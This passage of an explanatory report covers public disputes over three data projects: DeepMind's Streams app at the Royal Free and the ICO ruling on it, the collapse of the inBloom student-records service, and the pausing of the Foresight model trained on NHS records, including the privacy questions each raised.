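Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hodson, a journalist at *The Economist*, published the most detailed case against the deal in March 2017. They cited the hospital's own figure that kidney injury affects about one inpatient in six. Even allowing for people whom clinicians would monitor but never treat, many patients had no care relationship with DeepMind, including those who had gone home years earlier or died. They argued that, by the hospital's reasoning, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient in case one of them someday needed Streams. They proposed fetching a patient's history only after the blood test that starts the process, and said the hospital's systems should be able to do this if they couldn't already.

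Their other objections concerned DeepMind's and Google's power. DeepMind had publicly promised that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", but the agreement contained no such term. They thought DeepMind had so much freedom to decide how to use the data that it was arguably a data controller alongside the hospital, with a controller's legal duties. They also feared that early access to NHS data would give Google a lead that smaller companies could not close, and asked what the public would receive in return.

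The ICO had opened its own investigation in 2016, after press reports. medConfidential, which had campaigned against care.data, complained to the ICO and to Caldicott that June. The ICO announced its ruling on July 3, 2017, in *Royal Free - Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law*. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, found that the hospital had breached four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998, covering fair and lawful processing, excessive data, individuals' rights, and security. Patients had not known their records were being used this way and would not reasonably have expected it. She was also not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million records.

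The ruling was against the hospital. Denham rejected the argument that DeepMind was a joint controller and treated it as the hospital's data processor. She could have imposed a fine of up to £500,000 but did not. She asked the hospital to sign an undertaking, a formal promise, to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in those trials;
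- complete a privacy impact assessment, with steps to make the project more transparent;
- commission an independent audit and share the results with her.

Streams had gone live in February and stayed in use. The law firm A&O Shearman explained that the undertaking let the app keep using the data while the hospital corrected its arrangements.

DeepMind replied the same day in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. It noted that the ruling had raised no concern about the security of the data, but said it had concentrated on building tools for doctors and nurses and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote. In November 2016, DeepMind and the Royal Free had already replaced the 2015 agreement with a much more detailed contract, which DeepMind published. The hospital had also put up posters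 and prepared leaflets for patients by the time of the reply, and DeepMind had appointed a panel of nine outside reviewers, although Powles and Hodson doubted that people chosen by the company would challenge it.

The argument about confidentiality continued after the ruling. Linklaters, the law firm that carried out the audit, concluded in May 2018 that the hospital had not breached patients' confidence, because sharing the records would not have troubled the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott objected, in a letter to the ICO (2018), that the test should be what the patient expects, not the clinician's conscience. The ICO agreed that the audit's approach was inconsistent with accepted thinking, but said that the common law was outside its powers.

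In *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office reported that the hospital had completed the required data protection actions. It also accepted that the hospital had shown that safe testing needed large volumes of data, contrary to its own finding two years earlier.

### Did Streams help patients?

The main published evidence is *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included DeepMind staff, among them its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They studied the app together with a specialist team that received the alerts and followed a set treatment plan, so it is impossible to say how much the app contributed by itself. An earlier randomized trial had found that text-message alerts alone made no difference, and they thought that a planned response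 might.

The researchers studied people who already had kidney injury when they reached the emergency department. The Royal Free Hospital had 755 such cases in the nine months to January 2017 and 439 between May and September 2017, after the launch. For comparison, Barnet Hospital, which was part of the same trust but did not have Streams, had 1,015 and 422 cases in the same periods. For each hospital, the researchers estimated the weekly trend before the launch and checked whether results jumped or the trend changed afterward.

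The main outcome was kidney recovery, defined as a creatinine level no more than 120 percent of the patient's usual level by discharge. Recovery did not jump. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.87, so the study could not exclude either a large benefit or a large harm. The recovery trend at the Royal Free improved slightly, but not reliably more than at Barnet, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

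The other outcomes included deaths within 30 days, dialysis, intensive care and readmission. Of 20 estimates, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. Patients' stays became shorter at both the Royal Free and Barnet. Without Barnet for comparison, the researchers might well have credited Streams with the change at the Royal Free.

The clearest gains were in how staff worked. The study drew on the notes of 508 patients at the Royal Free from January to September of 2016 and the same months of 2017.

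| At the Royal Free Hospital | Before Streams | After Streams | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff failed to recognize | 33 of 266 (12.4%) | 8 of 242 (3.3%) | Yes |
| Median time to treatment, drugs harming the kidneys | 207.5 minutes | 145 minutes | Yes, narrowly |
| Median time to treatment, infection or fluid loss | 114 minutes | 100 minutes | No |
| Median time to treatment, blocked urinary tract | 268 minutes | 224 minutes | No |
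| Median time to treatment, kidney disease itself | 515.5 minutes | 1,087 minutes | No (14 patients in all) |

A specialist typically reviewed an alert within 12 minutes. The Royal Free missed a quarter as many cases as before, which is a real improvement in care, but the researchers had no equivalent figures from Barnet, so part of the improvement could be due to something else at the Royal Free.

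Connell and colleagues suggested several reasons why better recognition did not lead to better recovery. Creatinine rises only some time after the damage begins, and many emergency patients have been ill for days before they arrive. The Royal Free was already doing well before the launch, when 15.0 percent of these patients died within 30 days, compared with 18.1 percent nationally. Barnet was running its own improvement projects, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Hughes estimated that Streams sent about 52,000 alerts over its lifetime, which shows that the hospital used it heavily but not that patients did better.

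### From DeepMind to Google

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and the team behind it would move to Google Health, a new unit of its parent company. The panel of outside reviewers ended, and a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge (2018) that it had suited a British organization but was unlikely to suit a global one.

Critics saw this as breaking a promise to keep the data separate from Google's products and services, since the app that used the data was now itself a Google product. In practice the change was narrower. The hospitals remained the data controllers, Google needed their agreement to take over the contracts, and there is no evidence that anyone combined the records with Google accounts. Even so, Powles and Hodson had been right that a public assurance gives little protection if the contract leaves it out, and this one had never bound the company to keep Streams out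 of Google.

The hospitals could have refused because, as The Verge reported, their contracts contained break clauses. The Royal Free instead signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs several hospitals in west London, also transferred its contract. According to Imperial's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*, the new terms allowed Google Health to use the data only to provide Streams.

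### The patients' claim against Google

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the data. He brought his first claim in 2021 under data protection law. He dropped it after the Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave no compensation for losing control of personal data unless the person had suffered financial loss, injury or distress. In April 2022 he sued again for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that depends on whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

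Outside competition law, England has no procedure designed for class actions. One person may sue on behalf of many only if they all have "the same interest", and both sides accepted that this meant every one of the 1.6 million needed a realistic chance of winning. Prismall's lawyers therefore had to argue the case of the weakest claimant. Williams imagined someone whose record held only trivial details of a short visit and who had already made those details public. Google's lawyers observed that Prismall himself had given press interviews about his condition. In May 2023 Williams decided that the weakest claimant would lose, so the whole claim had to fail.

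The Court of Appeal upheld this decision in December 2024, remarking that such a group claim is "always going to be very difficult to bring" (Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether any patient had a valid claim (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024, *Prismall v Google*). Both sides accepted that individual patients might succeed if they sued in time. The courts therefore never settled whether the transfer had misused anyone's private information, and few patients would pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

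### Why Streams ended

In about November 2019, two months after signing with Google Health, the Royal Free stopped using Streams for its original purpose, detecting kidney injury, and had much of the older data deleted. Williams recorded no reason for this. Clinicians kept using the app to look up patients' results, and Google withdrew it later.

In 2021 Google Health told Imperial that it planned to shut Streams down, and Imperial stopped using the app at the end of July. The wider announcement came days after news that Google was breaking up its health division. Olsen, in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, reports that Google said it had decided to close the app before the reorganization. Olsen also reports that nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using it. The Royal Free kept it until January 2023.

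The company made the decision four years after the ruling, and its statement addressed the timing but not the cause. Nothing in the sequence of events suggests that public objection was the cause. Campaigners demanded in 2017 that DeepMind delete the records, but it was allowed to keep using them. No hospital is known to have left over privacy, and Imperial signed its first contract with DeepMind in December 2016, at the height of the dispute. Weak demand is a likelier explanation, since The Verge found in 2018 that the Royal Free was still the only hospital using Streams with patients. The controversy may have put some hospitals off, however.

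Objections changed the project while it was running. Journalists and campaigners brought in the regulators, and without them patients would probably not have learned how much data DeepMind held. The detailed contract, the published terms and the notices to patients all followed. By the definitions used for these cases, Streams changed and continued, then closed for other reasons.

If public objection ended any part of the deal, it was most likely the larger plan to train models on these patients' records, but no one has produced the evidence that would settle the question. In July 2016, more than two months after the *New Scientist* story, Powis wrote that the hospital's research goals with DeepMind extended to patient deterioration in general. Google later told the High Court that it had pursued only the kidney alerts. Prismall's lawyers complained that Google had not explained when or why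 it dropped Patient Rescue.

Patients had far less power over Streams than GPs had over care.data, because the app needed the agreement of only one hospital trust, which had asked for it.

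## inBloom and the records of American schoolchildren

inBloom was an American nonprofit that stored pupils' records for schools. Unlike Streams, it depended on several states and their school districts continuing to take part, and each could leave on its own. It launched in February 2013 with nine states listed as partners, and on April 21, 2014, it announced that it would close.

InBloom fits the popular account better than care.data or Streams does. A judge upheld its most important contract, its database was running, and parents' objections led it to close. Nobody knows whether it would have helped children learn.

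### One store for many school systems

School districts kept grades, attendance and test results in separate programs that could not easily exchange data, and each new piece of classroom software needed its own connection to them. InBloom offered one online database with a common interface, so a software company could connect once and then use the records of any member district that allowed it.

Greg Mortimer, chief information officer of Jefferson County, a Colorado district with 85,000 pupils, expected this to save money. He had commissioned dashboards that show teachers which pupils are struggling with which skills. New York planned a statewide portal that, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2013), would include early warnings about pupils who were falling behind.

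The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation provided most of inBloom's $100 million, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York provided the rest. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), the fullest history of the project, is based on 18 interviews. It traces the idea to Wireless Generation, a software company whose leaders argued in 2008 that newcomers could not afford to sell to thousands of separate school districts. They thought smaller companies could compete with the big publishers if districts bought together. InBloom therefore depended on a large membership from the beginning.

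Administrators could fill in more than 400 optional fields for each pupil. According to Verdict's *Who Is Looking at Your Kids' School Data?* (2013), these included "foster parent", "pregnant teen", "perpetrator", "victim" and a place on the "principal's watch list". Many other fields, such as grades and attendance, contained information that schools already shared with companies.

Each state or district decided what to upload and which companies could see it. InBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, compared the service to a vault that a district filled and inBloom locked. Education Week (2013) quoted inBloom's published commitments, which barred inBloom and participating vendors from selling pupils' data. But inBloom also warned in its privacy policy that it "cannot guarantee the security of the information stored".

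### Why schools did not need parents' consent

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires a school to get a parent's permission before disclosing a pupil's records, but inBloom relied on two exceptions.

The first treats a contractor as a "school official" if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school keeps direct control of the records. The federal education department wrote this into its regulations in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). Critics called it a loophole. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends the rule by comparing the contractor to a company that runs a bank's website and acts only for the bank.

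The second exception lets education authorities share records with an "authorized representative" who audits or evaluates education programs. The department had limited this role to an authority's own employees and contractors. The Forum for Youth Investment's *First Look FERPA* (2018) explains that a 2011 rule widened it to any person or body the authority designates. The rule, published as the U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2011), also required a written agreement with each representative and set a penalty of at least five years without access for anyone who improperly passed records on.

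Opponents often blamed the 2011 rule for inBloom, but inBloom's lawyer, Steve Winnick, said the project relied mainly on the contractor exception. In an article excerpted by the privacy blog PogoWasRight, he called evaluation a "secondary benefit". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued to overturn the 2011 rule. A federal court dismissed the case in September 2013 without deciding whether the rule was valid, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

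### How the members left

Leonie Haimson, who ran a New York parents' group called Class Size Matters, began writing against the project in 2011. In January 2013 she and other parents warned in a post, reprinted on Diane Ravitch's blog (2013), that nine states planned to share children's records with private corporations without consent. They circulated a fact sheet for all nine states. They sent New York's education department 16 factual questions, which it refused to answer, according to NYC Public School Parents, the organizers' own blog.

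Reuters reported the protests on March 4, the day a large education technology conference opened in Texas with inBloom as a sponsor. About 150 people came to a parents' meeting in New York City in April, but neither inBloom nor the Gates Foundation sent anyone.

Teachers' unions, civil liberties groups, and critics of standardized testing and of the Common Core joined the parents in opposing inBloom, though these groups agreed on little else. The Common Core, a set of shared curriculum standards, was under attack from both left and right. In Jefferson County, Tea Party conservatives made inBloom an issue in a school board election.

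| Date | Member | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Louisiana | The state superintendent withdrew pupils' data, a day after defending the arrangement to the state school board |
| May 2013 | Delaware, Georgia, Kentucky | Officials said they had never committed to the project |
| August 2013 | North Carolina | The only pilot district pulled out without giving a reason |
| November 2013 | Colorado | Jefferson County, the only pilot district, left after the election changed its school board |
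| During 2013 | Illinois | The state stayed in but put its effort into a system of its own |
| November 2013 | Massachusetts | Officials were still evaluating the project, and had uploaded nothing by May |
| April 2014 | New York | The state education department dropped inBloom after the legislature forbade it to share the data |

This list shows a less dramatic decline than the usual summary, in which inBloom fell from nine states to three in seven months. Reuters found only three active participants as early as May 2013, in a report that The Christian Science Monitor published as *Student privacy issue arises with national record database*. An inBloom spokesman admitted that the original list of partners had been "confusing". Parents may have scared off the three states that denied ever joining, but inBloom had also counted members it did not have.

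New York was the exception. It planned to upload records on nearly all of its 2.6 million pupils, and it required districts to take part to receive their share of Race to the Top, a federal grant program. About 40 districts asked to leave even though they could lose the money. Bill de Blasio, soon to be mayor of New York City, promised to stop sharing data on the city's 1.1 million pupils. In December 2013, 50 Democrats in the State Assembly asked the education commissioner to withhold the data.

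Twelve parents had sued in November, and Justice Thomas Breslin ruled against them in February 2014 (Herold, 2014, *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom*). He found that the state had a reasonable basis for the agreement and a legitimate purpose for transferring the data. He also noted an official's sworn statement that the new system could support more security features than those districts were using.

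The parents had already taken their case to the legislature, which ended the arrangement within weeks through a clause in the state budget. The clause, published by the New York State Senate as *Release of student information to certain entities*, forbids the education department to provide any pupil's information, even de-identified, to a "shared learning infrastructure service provider", and orders the deletion of whatever such a provider already holds. The definition of a provider closely matches inBloom and exempts public bodies. Legislators wrote the clause under pressure from parents and schools, after a judge had approved the contract.

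### Why New York's departure ended the service

InBloom was free at first but planned to charge $2 to $5 per pupil each year from 2015. The nine states on its list had more than 11 million pupils, so fees for all of them would have totaled $22 million to $55 million a year. The three participants active in May 2013 had plans covering about 3.2 million pupils, or roughly $6 million to $16 million a year in fees. Without New York, annual fees would have been at most $3 million, even if Illinois and Jefferson County had both stayed.

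Each departure also made inBloom less useful to those who remained. A software company would rebuild its product around a common interface only if enough districts used it, and a district gained little from an interface that few products supported. Most members could leave easily, since they were not yet paying anything and still had their old systems. A single official could decide to withdraw Louisiana, and a single elected board could withdraw Jefferson County. In England, by contrast, the GPs who resisted care.data had a legal duty to take part.

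inBloom's centralized design made this weakness worse. Technology staff in Bloomington, Illinois, wanted to run their own copy of the software. According to their chief technology officer, James Peterson, inBloom replied that it would not have 50 copies around the country. Separate copies would have reduced the savings, but a member could have kept its own running after others left. Illinois built a system along those lines.

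InBloom might have failed even without the protests. Companies that already managed pupils' records for districts saw it as a threat, and one technical expert told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom was "already dying on the buy-in" from vendors. New York City's earlier database, built partly by Wireless Generation, had cost more than $80 million, and many teachers and principals did not use it as intended. These problems might have ended inBloom more slowly, but they do not explain why New York's legislature banned it.

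### Hypothetical harms and parents whom nobody asked

No breach or misuse of inBloom's data came to light. Streichenberger blamed "generalized public concerns about data misuse" in his closing letter, which Herold (2014) reprinted in *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns*. Some people told Bulger and colleagues that the opposition resembled the anti-vaccination movement. An inBloom board member argued in *inBloom's Collapse Offers Lessons For Innovation In Education* (Education Next) that inBloom would have protected pupils far better than the existing patchwork of systems.

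inBloom's central store may well have been safer than a typical district's own computers, but the parents who sued had a reasonable objection. Newsday's *Parents' suit aims to stop state's education cloud data plan* reported their argument that a breach of a local system stays local. Suppose 100 districts of equal size each run a 1 percent risk a year of losing their own records, while a central store runs a 0.5 percent risk of losing everyone's. The central store halves the number of records lost in an average year, but a parent who understands that could still object to the risk of losing all of them at once, which could hardly happen with separate systems.

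Many parents objected even without a breach. In NYC Public School Parents' *The pushback begins* (2013), Haimson replied to Winnick that most parents did not care which version of FERPA allowed the sharing, because it was wrong to hand over such information without asking them. Karen Sprowal, whose son attended a New York City school, said "it would have been fine" if officials had been open and included parents while developing the system, according to Engaging Parents in School, a teacher's blog. But she had earlier told Reuters that storing her son's medical details indefinitely felt like "a violation", so consultation might not have been enough for her.

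The best evidence for the parents' complaint comes from an inBloom supporter, Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who worked in data science. She saw it as a "great opportunity" to see what the school knew about her children, but she too struggled to get answers from officials.

Bulger and colleagues tend to side with the developers about the risks and with the parents about the communication. They blame changes of leadership, the rush to launch at full scale while federal grants were available, and technical or legal answers to emotional questions. New York's communications director recalled asking what the product did and getting no examples he could use. But most of the people they interviewed had worked on inBloom or for schools and companies connected with it. Data & Society, the institute that published the study, had received money from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, and co-author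 McCormick had worked for a contractor on New York's portal. The researchers disclose these ties and say no funder influenced the work.

Jefferson County's experience suggests that better communication might not have saved inBloom. The district trained teachers and made explanatory videos that other districts admired, and officers of the teachers' union spoke for the project, but the district still left. The superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, later thought the district should first have spent about a year holding meetings with parents. But anger over a proposed statewide tax increase also helped elect the new board majority, so the vote was not only about pupils' data.

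### New laws and the same vendors

State legislators introduced more than 400 bills on pupils' data after the dispute, though many did not become law. California passed the best-known one in 2014. It bars online school services from selling pupils' information, using it to target advertisements, or building profiles of pupils for commercial purposes. New York's broader law, passed alongside its ban on inBloom, took effect in April 2015. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *New York Education Law Section 2D* (2020), the law bars vendors from using personal data for marketing or commercial purposes and directs districts to collect less. Haimson co-chairs the coalition, which grew out of the campaign against inBloom.

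Neither of these laws would necessarily have outlawed inBloom, whose rules already forbade selling the data. They did more to restrain the companies that were already handling pupils' records. When inBloom closed, Pearson's PowerSchool held records on about 13 million American pupils, more than inBloom's nine listed states had combined. A Fordham University study found that 95 percent of districts used online services run by outside companies. Its co-author Joel Reidenberg told Congress that fewer than 7 percent of the contracts restricted the sale of pupils' data, according to IAPP's *At Congressional Hearing on Student Privacy, FERPA's Scope, Contracts Take Center Stage*. In March 2014, according to EPIC, Google admitted in a sworn statement that it scanned pupils' emails to compile keywords for advertising.

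These companies drew less opposition than inBloom, although parents had at least as much reason to worry about them. Bulger and colleagues suggest that inBloom was vulnerable because it worked out its prices and policies in public, while private companies did so out of sight. Commercial vendors also signed up districts one at a time, so critics had no single launch to protest and no published list of states to press to withdraw. After inBloom shut down, districts kept buying separate, closed products. Bulger told Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) that most current products would fail the tests that critics had applied to inBloom.

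New York has since tried to make those purchases safer. In November 2023 the New York State Education Department joined a national consortium that gives districts pre-negotiated privacy agreements with software companies, according to NYSSBA's *Schools in NYS have a new way to protect student data privacy* (2024). Two months earlier the department had won $3.75 million in federal money to start a new statewide data system. This time it plans to build a small demonstration first, which it says is necessary to win the support of parents and teachers.

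## Foresight, an AI model trained on 57 million patients' records

Foresight is the first project described here that trained an AI model on people's records, though DeepMind had planned to. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained the model on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England to predict what would happen to a patient next. They announced it in May 2025. GPs' representatives objected later that month, NHS England paused the project within days, and it has not restarted.

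No regulator has said publicly whether the project was lawful, and no figures on how well the model predicts have left NHS England's computers.

### How the model works

Hospitals and GPs record diagnoses, prescriptions, operations and admissions as standard codes. Arranged by date, one person's codes form a sequence, much like the words in a text. Foresight is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and uses everything earlier in a sequence to estimate what comes next. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next code. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty, which is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the code that actually came next. A probability of 2 percent gives a penalty of 3.9, and 20 percent gives 1.6. Over billions of events, the parameters come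 to reflect which conditions and treatments tend to follow which.

Each sequence in the national model contains facts about the patient that do not change, markers for the calendar year and the patient's age, and any number of coded events (Ellershaw, 2025, *Foresight* slides). An invented patient's sequence might read "female, 2019, age 63, type 2 diabetes, metformin, 2021, age 65, positive Covid test, emergency admission, pneumonia".

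Suppose a planner wants to know a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next year. The model gives every code a probability of coming next, perhaps 30 percent for another metformin prescription and 0.5 percent for a heart attack. Software draws one code at random in those proportions, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until a year has passed, producing one possible future. If the software generates 1,000 futures and 70 include a heart attack, the patient's forecast risk is 7 percent, give or take a percentage point or two from random sampling. The same futures also give the patient's risk of a stroke, another admission or death, whereas an ordinary risk calculator covers one outcome.

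The researchers first built Foresight for hospitals. *Foresight* (2022), a preprint, described the model, and *Foresight* (2024), in The Lancet Digital Health, reported tests of it. The data came mainly from two London NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, and software turned doctors' written notes into codes. The next disorder in a patient's timeline was among the model's ten most likely candidates 68 percent of the time at King's and 76 percent at Maudsley, though allowing ten guesses is generous. Five clinicians also judged its top suggestion relevant for 33 of 34 invented patients. Neither test shows that patients do better when a doctor has the forecast.

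The national version covered far more people in less depth, without doctors' notes, laboratory results or scans. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, an earlier poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while the 2025 slides give 57 million people and about 8 billion events. The team trained several versions, which may explain some of the differences.

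According to Ellershaw, the researchers used the architecture of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but started from random parameters, so Foresight learned nothing from Meta's training data. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) and other press reports described the project as using Llama 2, which is true only of the design. The model had 243 million parameters and trained in four days on eight Nvidia chips. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing, and NHS England states that neither could see the data or the model. All the work took place inside NHS England's secure data environment, the kind of system the NHS adopted after care.data.

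### A GP database collected for Covid

The pandemic led to the national collection of GP records that care.data and its successor had failed to create. In 2020 the government directed NHS Digital to gather coded GP records from across England for Covid purposes only, and the collection never stopped. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator (the ICO), describes the dataset as the full coded history of every patient who had not registered an objection with their GP.

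Foresight's researchers got access to this data through an arrangement made at the start of the pandemic. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, had an agreement with NHS England on behalf of a group of universities studying Covid and heart disease. A unit of the charity, the BHF Data Science Centre, ran a board that approved individual projects under that agreement. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the public register entry for Foresight, gives December 2023 as both the start date and the approval date. It lists 29 datasets, including the Covid GP data and records of maternity care, mental health services and talking therapies. According to Ellershaw's slides, the model used eight datasets.

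The universities announced the project on May 7, 2025, with supportive quotations from two cabinet ministers. medConfidential later complained that the original briefing had barely mentioned the restriction to Covid research and that officials had edited pages to stress it after the row began. The restriction was public from the start, and Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it on May 8. But the announcement focused on heart attacks, prevention and health inequalities, so a reader could easily have missed that the model was supposed to be about Covid.

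On May 29 the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), emailed NHS England to recommend that it refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, told Digital Health News that GPs had not known data collected for Covid research was training an AI model (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, said in a statement that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). By June 3 NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer carried out a review.

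NHS England replied that the data sharing agreement behind the project had gone to its GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the college. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found that the group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight began. It found no mention of an AI model. Both statements can be true, because the profession's representatives had seen an agreement for Covid research but apparently not a plan to train a general model under it.

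medConfidential's complaint also summarizes what happened to the approval route. In early June, NHS England stopped HDR UK from approving new projects under the agreement and sent them to its independent Advisory Group for Data. A week later that group looked at the pending projects that HDR UK had already approved and declined to support most of them. medConfidential is a hostile witness, but these decisions are in NHS England's own minutes. They suggest that the charity's checks were looser than the ones other researchers faced, although they say nothing directly about Foresight, which never went before the group.

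### Was it Covid research?

The researchers had a serious argument for building Foresight. According to the register entry, during the pandemic the NHS needed to know who was vulnerable, but most models built to help answered one narrow question, such as the risk of death after admission with Covid. Those models can't help with a new question, or with a patient whose rare disease was missing from their data. A model trained on everyone's whole history could answer questions nobody had thought of, including questions about the next pandemic. It could also help researchers check whether predictions were worse for some ethnic groups.

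Covid was also part of the planned tests. Ellershaw's slides describe predicting people's risk of about 1,500 diseases, either in the 30 days after a Covid infection or over all of 2023. The team would check whether the model ranked people correctly by risk and whether its percentages were accurate, meaning that about one in ten people given a 10 percent risk fell ill. The team would then compare the results with those of a simple statistical model that ignores the order of events.

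The limit excludes little, because it covers the pandemic's indirect effects and admits 1,500 diseases. Covid disrupted almost all health care, so almost any illness in 2023 could count as an indirect effect. The same register entry lists virtual screening, simulated clinical trials and a contribution to "UK Sovereign foundation models" among the expected benefits, none of which depends on Covid. Ellershaw's stated aims included showing that the NHS could train AI on national data and stimulating debate about how it should use that data for all patients.

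A GP who agreed to send records for Covid research would probably not have expected them to help train a general model on every kind of record for every kind of illness. That expectation is close to the test that Dame Fiona Caldicott applied to the Royal Free. A narrower defense is that the Covid limit should apply only to how people use the model, so a general model would comply if it were used only for Covid questions. This is coherent, and the researchers did say they would need permission to go further, but training had already used the records for more than Covid.

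### Personal data and opt-outs

NHS England initially said that it had anonymized the data and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law, "would therefore not apply", according to DESIblitz. The British Heart Foundation also called the data anonymous. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers and given each person a code, which lawyers call pseudonymization. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), pseudonymized data is still personal data.

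medConfidential's example is a woman who has had three children. NHS England had removed the children's dates of birth, but the dates of the mother's maternity care were still there. Suppose 100,000 women in England had three babies during the five years that the records cover. Three births at least nine months apart can fall on several hundred million combinations of dates, so the chance that any one of these women shares all three with another is well under one in a thousand. An acquaintance who knew the birthdays could pick out her record and read everything else in it. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, conceded to reporters that with such rich data it was very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be spotted, according to ZME Science.

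Chapman answered that the secure environment made up for this. That is a good answer on practical risk, since only approved researchers could get in and staff checked results before release. But if the data was personal, the GDPR's rules on purpose and openness applied however low the risk of exposure, and the GPs' complaint was about those rules. NHS England agreed in June 2025 that its data protection officer would review the project, but according to medConfidential's complaint a month later, it still maintained that no personal data was involved. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the health department, HDR UK, the researchers and the ICO all now agreed that the data was personal.

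The effect of opting out depended on which opt-out a patient had chosen. A type 1 objection, registered with the GP, kept that person's GP record out of the Covid dataset and so out of Foresight, but it did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national disease registries. The national data opt-out had no effect because it does not apply to the Covid data. medConfidential accepts that this exception was legitimate for pandemic work, but argues that it is justified only for that purpose. If Foresight was not really Covid research, millions of people had told the NHS not to use their records in this way, and nobody checked their choice.

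### Does the trained model still contain the records?

The model is almost certainly too small to hold everybody's history, even with compression. At the usual four bytes each, its 243 million parameters take up slightly under a gigabyte, or about 17 bytes for each of the 57 million people. Storing one code from a vocabulary of 40,000 takes about two bytes, so there is room for roughly nine events per person, while the average person has about 175.

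Foresight could still hold some patients' records. Neural networks trained this way sometimes reproduce unusual sequences from their training data, and a model may store more about some people than others. Unusual medical histories are also the easiest to trace to a person. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the start of a real patient's history and checking whether it predicts that person's later rare diagnosis much more confidently than a second model trained without that patient's data. medConfidential complained that the project had not assessed how it would show that the model contained no personal data.

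Other teams have released models trained on health records. *MOTOR* (2023) describes the precautions American researchers took before releasing one. They used only coded, de-identified data, checked every piece of text in the model's vocabulary by hand, and required users to register and promise not to extract information about patients. Foresight's training data was also coded and de-identified. These steps reduce what a leak could reveal, but they don't measure whether the model has memorized any patient's records.

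The researchers and NHS England dealt with the uncertainty by treating the model as if it contained records. The model and its predictions had to stay in the secure environment, under the same agreement as the data. This was prudent, but it meant no hospital could use Foresight. medConfidential proposes that researchers test models inside the environment and export only what they learn, such as that a drug works better for certain patients. This would suit research but would not help a doctor who wants a forecast for a particular patient.

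If a patient objects after training, nobody can simply delete their record from the model. Retraining without it is a serious obstacle for commercial models with enormous training runs. Foresight took four days to train on eight chips, so NHS England could retrain it without the objectors' records whenever it chose.

### The regulator and the 2026 Directions

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on July 6, 2025, when the regulator was already looking into one from the BMA. The ICO has not published a finding. Its disclosure log, in ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that in September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

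The only account of the outcome is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on the leadership of HDR UK. According to this post, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO agreed that NHS England was the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK fell away, and it accepted NHS England's assurance that the project was Covid research. But it also found, according to the post, that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The campaigners think HDR UK misled the regulator, and cite an email address for requesting the data in the researchers' later preprint. That is weak evidence, but HDR UK's published procedures are better evidence because they gave its own board the power to approve or reject projects.

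Meanwhile the government changed what the Covid GP data could be used for. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026), a paper for NHS England's board, sets out the new rules, which took effect on February 10, 2026. NHS England must now share the data with approved studies unrelated to Covid, but only for participants who have given explicit consent or whom mental capacity law allows the study to include. The first three applicants are UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, which all study volunteers. GP practices do not have to do anything, because NHS England already holds the records.

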